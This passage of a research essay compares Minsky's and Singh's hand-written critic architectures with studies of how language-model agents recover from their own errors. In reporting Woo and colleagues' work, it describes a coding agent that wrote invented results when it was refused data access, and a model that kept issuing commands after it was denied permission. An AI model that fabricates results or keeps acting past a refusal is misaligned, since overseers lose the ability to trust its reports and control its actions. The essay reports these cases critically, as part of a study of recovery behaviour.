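The rules are sensible, but they leave out some of the hardest work. Changing the description was the most useful step, but the rule doesn't specify a new one. The people who spent hours on the board with two missing corners would have agreed that they needed a better description. The first rule can also make matters worse. People kept using the long method on Luchins's water jar problems because the problems seemed familiar.

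When several critics respond at once, a system could follow the one with the highest priority, the strongest response, or the most specific advice. Minsky expects such simple policies to fail in complex situations, so he adds higher-level critics. If too many critics respond, these make the system describe the problem in more detail, and if too few respond, more abstractly. After a series of failures, they switch to a different set of critics. Minsky suggests that once we solve a hard problem, we should create a new critic that recognises problems of that type and connects them to the strategy that worked.

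Switching would be slow if each way of thinking had to start from nothing. Minsky proposes avoiding this with a panalogy (short for "parallel analogy"), which links several descriptions of the same thing, such as the picture of Mary giving Jack a book and the guess at her motive. Minsky (2008) thinks a person with five or six such descriptions can switch between them in a tenth of a second.

Singh, Minsky and Eslick (2004), in *Computing commonsense*, describe how a panalogy might help a mobile robot. One part of its program plans a route on a map, and the route passes another robot, Robbie. The panalogy copies this fact to a part that deals with social matters, which has a rule that talkative robots cause delays. A critic can then reject the route before the robot sets off. Immediately updating every description reveals such problems early, but the work may prove unnecessary.

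### Two robots and a table leg

EM-ONE, the program in Singh's thesis, was the first implementation of this model. Minsky's design has six layers of critics, and Singh built the lowest three. Reactive critics propose actions, deliberative critics predict the results of those actions, and reflective critics look for mistakes in the predictions. The critics' knowledge consists of short stories in a formal notation, such as one in which a robot attaches a stick to a board.

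Singh tested EM-ONE with two simulated robots, Green and Pink. Green's goal is a table, and there is already a board with two legs:

1. No stored story shows how to achieve the goal "a table", but one equates a table with a board and four attached sticks. EM-ONE restates the goal in those terms.
2. A reactive critic finds the story about attaching a stick and proposes that Green do the same.
3. Deliberative critics predict several possible results. One is that Pink will pull the stick off again, but EM-ONE rejects this because Pink is too far away.
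4. Green tries to attach the stick and fails.
5. A reflective critic searches the record of EM-ONE's recent reasoning. It finds that the predictions ignored a story in which a stick had to fit beneath the board, and it changes the prediction process to include that story.
6. EM-ONE now rejects the same action, because there is no room for the stick. With nothing else to propose, a critic turns to stories in which two robots cooperate, and Green calls Pink.

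Pink mistakenly concludes that Green is taking the table apart and starts to remove a leg. Green complains and tries to attach the stick again while Pink watches. Pink then lifts the board, and Green puts the leg in place.

EM-ONE traces a failure to a step in its own reasoning, corrects that step, and doesn't repeat the mistake, much as a person does when they think "I should have remembered that." This goes beyond switching to a backup method, and none of the other designs does quite the same thing.

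However, the reflective critic could find the missing knowledge only because a story in EM-ONE already mentioned the space beneath the board. Singh wrote the critics and stories for this scenario. He also divided it into ten scenes, each with its own network of critics, and passed information between the scenes and the simulator by hand. Because he knew in advance what would go wrong, the demonstration can't show how EM-ONE would handle a problem he hadn't anticipated. He proposed removing the upper layers to see how much they contribute, but left this for future work. He also left out panalogies, which he had planned to include.

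### Why hand-written recovery stayed narrow

All these designs recover from some failures that would stop the lock script, and several of them work on more than one kind of problem. But each depends on something a person supplied, such as a test, a list of differences or a critic. Singh and colleagues point out that such a program can't invent a new method when a situation falls outside what the programmer allowed for. The programmer has to find the cause, think of another approach and check it.

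The obvious remedy is to give programs more knowledge, both of how to fix their mistakes and of the everyday world. Gerald Sussman, whose 1973 program HACKER used critics to debug its own plans, suggested that researchers compile a large catalogue of critics. According to Singh, nobody did. Singh had more success collecting facts. More than 15,000 volunteers gave his Open Mind Common Sense website about 750,000 pieces of everyday knowledge, but the entries were often too vague or ambiguous for a program to use easily. By 2005, Cyc had over two million facts and rules, which were written much more carefully, but it had no layer that could examine its own reasoning.

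Larger collections also create new problems. Minsky says that once there are more than a few thousand rules, too many begin to apply to the same situation. Erik Mueller's ThoughtTreasure, a program for understanding stories, combined many methods of reasoning with about 100,000 pieces of knowledge, and eventually became too complicated to understand or improve. Singh expected similar trouble in large societies of critics. The system might become confused if too many critics responded at once, or do nothing if too few did. He thought such societies would need further critics to prevent this.

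Minsky could fairly reply that nobody tried his design on a large scale. In 2008 he said that he hadn't been able to get funding for it, and that Singh, who had died, had built the only prototype, a small one. Minsky guessed that a working system, able to do some of what a four-year-old can, would take five or six years. Morgan (2013), another MIT thesis, lists further work on a large critic-selector system, including a programming language for tracing its activity. One student could write only so many critics, so EM-ONE's narrowness is weak evidence against having many mechanisms.

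It is better evidence against writing all the critics by hand. People also use many critics, if Minsky is right, but they learn most of them, often from failures that nobody predicted. Singh hoped that a later system would also learn critics, by tracing each failure to its causes and turning those into a new critic. EM-ONE couldn't do this, so Singh had to write each new critic himself.

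## How language models handle their own errors

Nobody writes critics for a language model, yet an agent that uses one often tries something sensible when a command fails. Either the model learned to recover during ordinary training, or its developers had to add something to make it do so.

The answer could differ between kinds of recovery. For example, an agent that has to put last month's sales total in a report might get an error when it tries to open the sales file. It could retry the same command. It could switch methods, perhaps by searching for the file under another name. Or it could reframe the task, by realising that it needs the total, not the file, and that the total is in an email it has already read. Most studies count all three as recovery, so an agent with a high recovery rate may be good only at the easiest kind.

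### Looking for mistakes without feedback

In 2023 Jie Huang and colleagues tested whether language models could correct their own reasoning without outside help. A model answered a question, looked for problems with its answer, and then answered again. The models changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones, so their accuracy fell. GPT-4's accuracy on school arithmetic problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5%. GPT-3.5's fell slightly on the arithmetic and from 75.8% to 38.1% on common-sense questions.

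Some earlier studies found that self-correction helped, but the researchers used the answer key to decide when the model should stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the arithmetic questions rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. The model could fix about a third of its wrong answers when told which ones were wrong, so its weak point among the stages of human recovery was noticing the error. Telling it to look for problems in its answer may have made it worse at this, by implying that there were some.

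Language models can notice their mistakes more easily when they work as agents, because a failed command usually returns an error message, whereas a wrong sum looks much like a right one.

### Rewarding right answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported a more hopeful result in January 2025. It trained a model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check. The reward depended only on the final answer and its format, and DeepSeek gave the model no worked examples. During training, the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition for American high-school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its answers became much longer and began to include phrases such as "Wait, wait", followed by a review of earlier steps. DeepSeek called one of these passages an "aha moment".

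DeepSeek didn't reward checking or backtracking directly, so the training presumably favoured them because they led to more right answers. But the training may not have created them, since researchers at Sea AI Lab later found similar passages in the output of DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero started from.

Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues (2025) asked why this kind of training works much better on some models than on others. They used Countdown, a game in which you combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, with 2, 3 and 7 you can make 13 as 2 × 3 + 7. They gave the same reinforcement learning to two small models with about three billion weights each. After training, Qwen-2.5 solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama-3.2 about 30%. Even before training, Qwen checked its results and abandoned failed approaches more often than Llama.

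Gandhi and colleagues then showed Llama some examples of checking and backtracking before training it with reinforcement learning. Llama now improved about as much as Qwen, even when the examples ended in wrong answers. Further training to predict text rich in these habits had a similar effect. Reinforcement learning can strengthen backtracking only in a model that already backtracks sometimes, which would explain these results. On this account, recovery from errors emerges from general training, but it needs both stages. The model picks up a weak habit by predicting text in which people wrote down their false starts, and reinforcement learning strengthens it.

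Backtracking in Countdown requires the model to try a different sum, but not to see the puzzle in a new way. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (January 2026), Liv d'Aliberti and Manoel Horta Ribeiro looked for larger changes, in which a model drops one approach partway through an answer and takes up another. In over a million answers, these changes were rare, didn't become more common with training, and seldom improved accuracy. They did help when the researchers triggered them at points where the model was uncertain. So the models could make good use of a second approach but were bad at choosing when to look for one, which is the job Minsky gave to critics.

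### Recovery in everyday computer tasks

Agents that act on a computer get more feedback than a model doing sums. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,259 recordings of agents browsing websites, editing documents and spreadsheets, or moving between applications in *When to Intervene?*. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every label. In one recording, an agent looking for a flight clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It noticed the mistake at the next step, and three steps later it reopened the airline's website.

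The agents recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors (52%) without help. Recovery usually took two or three steps, although one took 78. In 172 cases the agent showed no sign of noticing the error, so some recoveries resulted just from carrying on with the task. For example, an agent might flip back and forth between two product pages after it has all the information it needs, then pick the right product.

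Three of the models worked on the same set of tasks:

| Model | Errors per recording | Recovered (%) | Recovered on tasks where all three made errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.9 | 45.6 | 43.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0 | 65.9 | 64.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.8 | 60.9 | 52.7 |

GPT-5 recovered from only 32.8% of its errors, but it did different tasks with a different harness. Its recordings also lacked screenshots, which made recoveries harder to confirm. Newer models have replaced all four. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made fewer errors than its predecessor and recovered from more of them. This suggests that recovery improves with general ability, but one pair of models is weak evidence of a trend.

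Duan and colleagues also asked whether recovering from an error helps an agent recover from later ones. They paired each error an agent had recovered from with every later error in the same recording. The agents recovered from 76.0% of the later errors when both errors were the same type, such as typing in the wrong field twice, and from 47.5% when the types differed. The researchers think the agents may reuse what worked the first time.

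The agents may have learned from their earlier errors, but we would expect a gap like this even if they had learned nothing. Suppose agents recover from 90% of misplaced clicks and 30% of wrong file paths, and make both errors equally often. Three-quarters of the errors they recover from will be misplaced clicks. They will then recover from 75% of later errors of the same type, which are mostly misplaced clicks, but only 45% of later errors of the other type, which are mostly wrong file paths. These figures are very close to the real ones, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the agents learned anything. A better test would compare how often agents recover from their first and second errors of one type, including cases in which they failed to recover from the first.

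Agents completed tasks no more often when they recovered from some of their errors than when they recovered from none, because one remaining error is often enough to ruin a spreadsheet. They completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none.

Duan and colleagues don't sort the recoveries into retrying, switching and reframing. The agent in the flight example had the right plan throughout and only had to carry it out properly. The short recovery times suggest that many of the other errors were equally shallow, since an agent can seldom reframe a problem and act on it in two steps.

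### People and models in the same games

Liu and colleagues compared people with models on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. They analysed 144 runs by 64 people who talked as they played, and 119 runs by models that used the VISTA, Schema or OPINE-World harness. The models were Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are much more recent than those in Duan and colleagues' ReInBench collection.

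| Kind of error | People recovered from | Models recovered from |
|---|---|---|
| An attempt that didn't achieve its goal | 916 of 1,002 (91%) | 728 of 822 (89%) |
| A wrong belief about the rules | 11 of 15 (73%) | 451 of 593 (76%) |
| A slip in carrying out a move | 134 of 136 (99%) | 6 of 7 (86%) |

The kinds of error roughly match the kinds of recovery. One person clicked just outside a button, saw that nothing happened, and clicked again a little further in, which is close to a retry. Another planned to put an orange object in place and then move a yellow one, but had to change the plan because moving the yellow object also moved the orange one. A third corrected a wrong belief, which is the nearest thing in the table to reframing. This player thought a shape had to enter another shape before it could change length, and later found that clicking the shape's white end was enough.

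People and models had similar recovery rates, and both had about seven failed attempts per run. But Liu and colleagues counted errors only in runs that ended in a win. Nobody wins a game without getting past whatever blocked them, so high recovery rates are almost guaranteed. The study leaves out people who gave up or ran out of time, as well as six runs in which models with these harnesses failed, so it can't show whether people or models get stuck more often.

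The 593 wrong beliefs don't show that models are mistaken more often than people, either. Models write down their theories in notes and code, where anyone can check them, while people say only some of what they think. More interestingly, models won games while 142 of these beliefs apparently remained uncorrected, so a player can win without fully understanding the rules.

People and models differed more clearly in how they looked for information. About 41% of the actions people took at least partly to learn something were exploration without a particular idea to test. For models it was 11%, though over a third of their actions combined several purposes. Such exploration may be useful when a player has run out of ideas worth testing.

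GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in the study, isn't among the 119 runs, but Liu and colleagues report how often it lost a correct idea. On the Standard harness, it later drifted away from 55 of the 221 main rules it had recognised (25%). On the Provider Adapter, which keeps more of the model's reasoning, it drifted away from 4 of 132 (3%). The true difference may be smaller, because much less of the evidence is public for the Provider Adapter runs. Still, a model that loses its reasons for rejecting a bad idea can easily return to it and then have to correct the same error again.

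### Noticing a loop without leaving it

Some failures look more like perseveration. In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark*, Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues (2026) had models try to get from one Wikipedia page to another, such as from "Banana" to "Ferrari", by following links. At each step, the model sees the current page's title, up to 50 links, and a list of the pages it has visited. It has 30 steps to reach the target.

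The best models won over 90% of the easy games, which need at least three or four links. On the hard games, which need at least seven or eight, Gemini 3.1 did best with 29%, and Claude Opus 4.6 won 16%. Both models date from early 2026, and nobody seems to have published results for their successors.

Gemini 3 revisited a page in 86% of the hard games. It won 10% of those games, but won all the hard games in which it never revisited a page. Claude Opus 4.5 revisited a page in 92% of the hard games and won 12% of those. Ziomek and colleagues read the reasoning behind 36 games by these two models and found that the models nearly always mentioned that they were repeating themselves. The models often kept moving between the same few pages anyway until they ran out of steps. Some of Milner's patients also noticed their card-sorting errors without correcting them.

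The figures exaggerate the problem, because any second visit to a page counts as a loop. That includes going back from a dead end to a promising page to try another link, which is what a good player should do. Losing runs also last for all 30 steps, which gives them more chances to revisit a page, so losing may cause some of the loops rather than the other way round. But sensible backtracking can't explain all of the looping, because in the hard games GPT-5 Nano went to its most-visited page about seven times on average.

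The models may loop partly because the prompt lists the pages they have visited but not their earlier reasoning. A model that returns to "France" has a record of its earlier visit but not of why it left. The official harness for ARC-AGI-3 also omitted earlier reasoning until OpenAI changed the settings. Rerunning the hard games with the reasoning kept would help test this explanation. If the loops disappeared, the models would have needed a record of their reasoning more than a better ability to replan.

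Ziomek and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B. After training, it won 67.5% of easy games, up from 22.5%, but still won none of the hard ones. These results don't rule out teaching recovery through training. The training rewarded the model for choosing the best link at a single step, so it never covered recovering from a mistake over several moves. A seven-billion-weight model may also be too small to store enough information about how distant topics connect.

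There is no human score for the hard games. On an easier set, people won 98.5% of games, while three leading models won them all with fewer wasted steps. People might well get stuck in loops too on a hard game, such as one that starts at an obscure French village and ends at a blood-clotting protein.

### The same error in a different place

If a model fails to recover, it may still have the ability to do so. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, gave 13 open models, with 3 to 70 billion weights, three kinds of error that call for different responses:

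- After a temporary fault, such as a dropped connection, the model should repeat the same command.
- If the command contains a mistake that the error message identifies, the model should correct it.
- If the model lacks permission, it should stop and tell the user.

In the first experiment, six models received the error in the result of the failed command, where it normally appears. After a temporary fault, the correct response was to repeat the command, but five of the models did so in at most 37% of cases. The researchers then removed the failed command and its result, and instead described the failure in a note attached to the user's request, without advice about what to do. The same five models then responded correctly to temporary and correctable errors almost every time. They were already able to retry, but the usual format didn't prompt them to.

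Moving the error made some models worse at stopping. Llama-3.1-8B kept issuing commands after it had been refused permission, and the instruction "Do not call any tool again" didn't stop it in any of 60 trials. When the instruction instead came in a new user message after the failed command, the model stopped in 59 of 60. The best position varied from model to model, and Woo and colleagues don't claim to have found one that works for all of them.

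Such large effects from small changes are hard to explain if recovery comes from understanding the situation. The woman at the door would look for another way in whether her flatmate told her the lock was broken or she read it on a note. Language models learn partly by continuing text, so they may respond to the form of a conversation as well as to the facts in it. Woo and colleagues describe an experiment on very small models in which keeping a record of the failed command raised the chance of repeating it from 6% to 54%. In another experiment, researchers presented the same mistaken claim either as the model's own thought or as coming from elsewhere. Models pointed out the mistake 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it was presented as coming from elsewhere. This difference may also help explain why Huang's models were so bad at checking their own answers.

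Woo and colleagues wrote software that detects failed commands and adds a short note with advice, such as that retrying should work. On ToolMaze, a set of tasks with deliberate faults, it raised the success rate after visible errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones. It made no measurable difference on another set, Loud/Quiet. The software often failed to identify the kind of error, and gave the right advice for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's visible errors. A version that was given the kind of every fault did 17 to 19 points better, so these models still benefited considerably from a good outside diagnosis.

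The software also made a coding agent more honest about failure. In 12 runs, a data service refused the agent access. Without the note, the agent wrote a file of invented results in five of them. With the note, it reported the problem every time and invented nothing. Twelve runs are few, and none of the 13 models is among today's strongest. Still, inventing data is a particularly bad response to an impasse, because the run would count as a success if nobody looked at the file.

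### When small fixes aren't enough

The note in these experiments helps a model respond to one error. It doesn't help an agent that gets no error message but makes no progress either. Kadu and Krishnan (2026), in *ReflexGrad*, designed a harness for that situation. The agent follows a set of written instructions, which the harness revises as it goes along:

1. After every action, a language model scores the agent's progress from 0 to 10.
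2. Every three steps, the harness makes a small change to the instructions, based on what has just happened.
3. If five scores in a row are below 4, it stops making small changes. It asks the model to find the root cause and write a new plan of one to three subgoals.
4. For the next five steps it leaves the plan alone, because the low scores from the old approach would otherwise lead it to interfere too early.

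In one task, the agent had to heat a tomato and put it in a cabinet. It took the tomato to the stove, where nothing it tried worked, and its scores stayed low. The diagnosis was that heating in this simulated house requires a microwave. The agent then heated the tomato in the microwave and finished the task.

Kadu and Krishnan tested their harness on 134 household tasks of this kind, all in text. They also ran it with only the small fixes and with only the diagnosis and new plan:

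| | GPT-5 (% solved) | Qwen-3-8B (% solved) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 46.3 | 35.1 |
| New plans only | 53.0 | 42.5 |
| Small fixes only | 69.4 | 61.2 |
| Both | 88.1 | 75.4 |

For GPT-5, the separate gains of 6.7 and 23.1 points add up to 29.8, but the complete harness gained 41.8. The new plans evidently help most after small fixes have dealt with the easier problems. This fits Minsky's view that an agent needs more than one way to recover and something that detects when to switch between them. The detector here is very simple, like his B-brain that only recognises repetition, and needs no knowledge of the objects in the task.

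But all of the harness's intelligence comes from one language model, which acts, scores the actions, diagnoses the failure and writes the plan. Kadu and Krishnan mainly added a rule about when to ask it which question. Someone who favours a single ingredient could say that the model could already recover and only needed prompting at the right time, as in the experiment by d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro. Someone who favours many mechanisms could reply that choosing the right time is part of recovering. The second view seems closer to the facts for GPT-5, which solved fewer than half the tasks without the harness. A newer model might not need the help, just as GPT-5.6 Sol could finish the ARC-AGI-3 games without some of the parts that had helped weaker models.

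A model can switch methods, such as from the stove to the microwave, only if it knows about another method. In a typical run, Qwen-3-8B still failed 33 tasks, 21 of them because it didn't know which appliance to use. It could tell that the food wasn't getting hot but couldn't suggest anything better. In 8 others it didn't reach the right object in time, and in 4 the scores were too high, so the harness kept going with a bad approach.

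Showing a model how to do a task can also take less computation than having it recover from errors. An example that shows a microwave in use, for instance, can save the model from having to work out why the stove isn't working. ReflAct, a simpler method, reached 80.6% on the same tasks with one worked example, compared with 75.4% for ReflexGrad on Qwen-3-8B. ReflAct needed about 10 model calls per task, while ReflexGrad needed about 100.

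### Lessons that preserve mistakes

An agent could gain such knowledge from its own failures if it kept notes from one task to the next. After a failed attempt, an agent using Reflexion, a 2023 method, writes down what went wrong and reads these notes before trying again. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) compares Reflexion with ReAct, a basic loop of reasoning and acting without such notes. On household tasks like those in ReflexGrad, Reflexion raised the success rate from 29.3% to 46.7% with one model, from 70.4% to 87.3% with another, and from 72.7% to 98.0% with a third.

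Other ways of storing lessons sometimes reduced success. ExpeL, which draws general rules from past attempts, raised two models' success rates by 18 and 24 points but lowered Llama-4-Scout's from 29.3% to 7.2%. Perhaps Llama-4-Scout was too weak to draw good lessons.

Wang and colleagues suggest how a bad lesson can persist. Suppose an agent wrongly concludes that it should always search the kitchen first. It then does so in every task, including many that it completes anyway. When it later reviews its successes, it finds that they all began in the kitchen and writes the same rule again. Deleting the original rule wouldn't help, because the records of its actions would still show the habit. The researchers found links between old and new lessons that fit this explanation, but they don't claim to have proved it.

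One remedy is for an agent to keep records of its past attempts but discard the advice it draws from them after each task. When a new task begins, the agent looks up similar attempts and may write new advice from them. It also tracks which kinds of advice have worked before, with no advice as one of the options. In tests of three models on three sets of tasks, this method had the highest average success in seven of the nine combinations. However, mistaken actions stay in the records, so an old error can still affect new advice.
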